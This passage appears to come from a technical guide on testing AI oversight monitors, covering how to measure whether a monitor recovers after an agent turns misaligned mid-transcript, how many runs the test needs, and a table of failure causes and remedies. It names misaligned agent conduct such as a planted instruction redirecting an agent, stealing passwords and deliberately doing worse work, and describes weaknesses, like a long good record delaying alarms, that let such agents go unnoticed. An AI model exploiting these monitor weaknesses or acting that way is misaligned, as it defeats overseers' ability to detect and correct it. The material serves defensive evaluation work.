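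In some transcripts, the agent should change midway, for example when a planted instruction turns an aligned agent misaligned. The developer should vary the length of the good record before the change and measure how long after the change the monitor takes to reach its alarm threshold. In the coin-toss example, this delay keeps growing with the length of the good record only if the monitor assumes no switching. The change should happen during a real run, because a monitor might detect the seam between two transcripts joined together.

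### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a remaining gap of 20 percentage points, and the scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 30. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the usual formula gives

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 20² ≈ 35.3

or about 36 runs per arm. Power is the chance that the test detects a gap of that size if it exists. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 142 runs per arm.

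This formula assumes the arms are independent, but here both copies read the same transcripts. If the two copies' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across transcripts, about 18 transcripts are enough, each read once with each summary. Repeated runs on one transcript are no substitute for more transcripts, because they provide little information about how the monitor handles other agents. Aligned and misaligned transcripts each need a full sample, because a monitor may recover from misplaced suspicion but not from misplaced trust.

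Showing that a gap has closed takes more data than finding one. With 36 independent runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points on either side of the estimate, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of up to about 14 points. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 277 runs per arm. The developer should also decide in advance which recording point will provide the main result, since testing every point raises the chance of a false finding.

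### From results to causes and remedies

Two further checks help to separate the possible causes of this pattern. The first runs an exact filter on the classifier's flags from the same transcripts. If the exact filter is also wrong, the problem lies in the model or the observations. If only the monitor is wrong, the problem lies in how it reads the transcript or updates its judgment. This matches Dixon's distinction between state-space risk and filtering risk. The second check gives the monitor a short list of the relevant facts instead of the transcript. If its mistake disappears, it had probably missed the evidence in the transcript. If the mistake persists, it is probably giving the evidence too little weight.

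| Result | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and both copies are right | The monitor recovers on this kind of transcript | Compare the recovery time with the time an agent needs to do harm |
| The gap closes but both copies are wrong | Wrong flag rates, a missing hypothesis or evidence lost in a long transcript | Correct the model, or record facts before judging them |
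| Both copies drift to the same middling score for every agent | Uninformative observations or forgetting that is too fast | Improve the classifier, lower the switch rate or lengthen the window |
| The gap shrinks, then levels off | The monitor applies the summary or its prior anew at each reading | Remove old verdicts from the prompt and carry the evidence forward |
| The gap hardly changes, even with obvious evidence | A belief of zero, or a monitor that repeats the earlier verdict | Add a floor and a second monitor that starts afresh |
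| The gap hardly changes, but only with subtle evidence | The hypotheses predict the same observations | Add a new source of evidence |
| The gap closes much more slowly than the exact filter's | The monitor gives each observation too little weight | Let a program add up the evidence |
| The delay after a change grows with the good record before it | The monitor assumes that agents never change | Add a floor or a switch rate, or use Page's rule |

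A widening gap is harder to interpret because a brief increase can be correct. In the coin-toss example, the gap between the exact filters grew from 49 to 64 points over the first five steps. If the gap between the copies keeps growing while the gap between the exact filters shrinks, the copies are probably interpreting ambiguous steps to fit their current estimates. A ledger of facts extracted without access to any verdict should reduce this bias.

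After each remedy, the developer should repeat the test on new transcripts, because a change that speeds up recovery may raise the false alarm rate. The planted goals should also vary, because a monitor that recovers quickly when an agent steals passwords may never recover when an agent does slightly worse work than it could.
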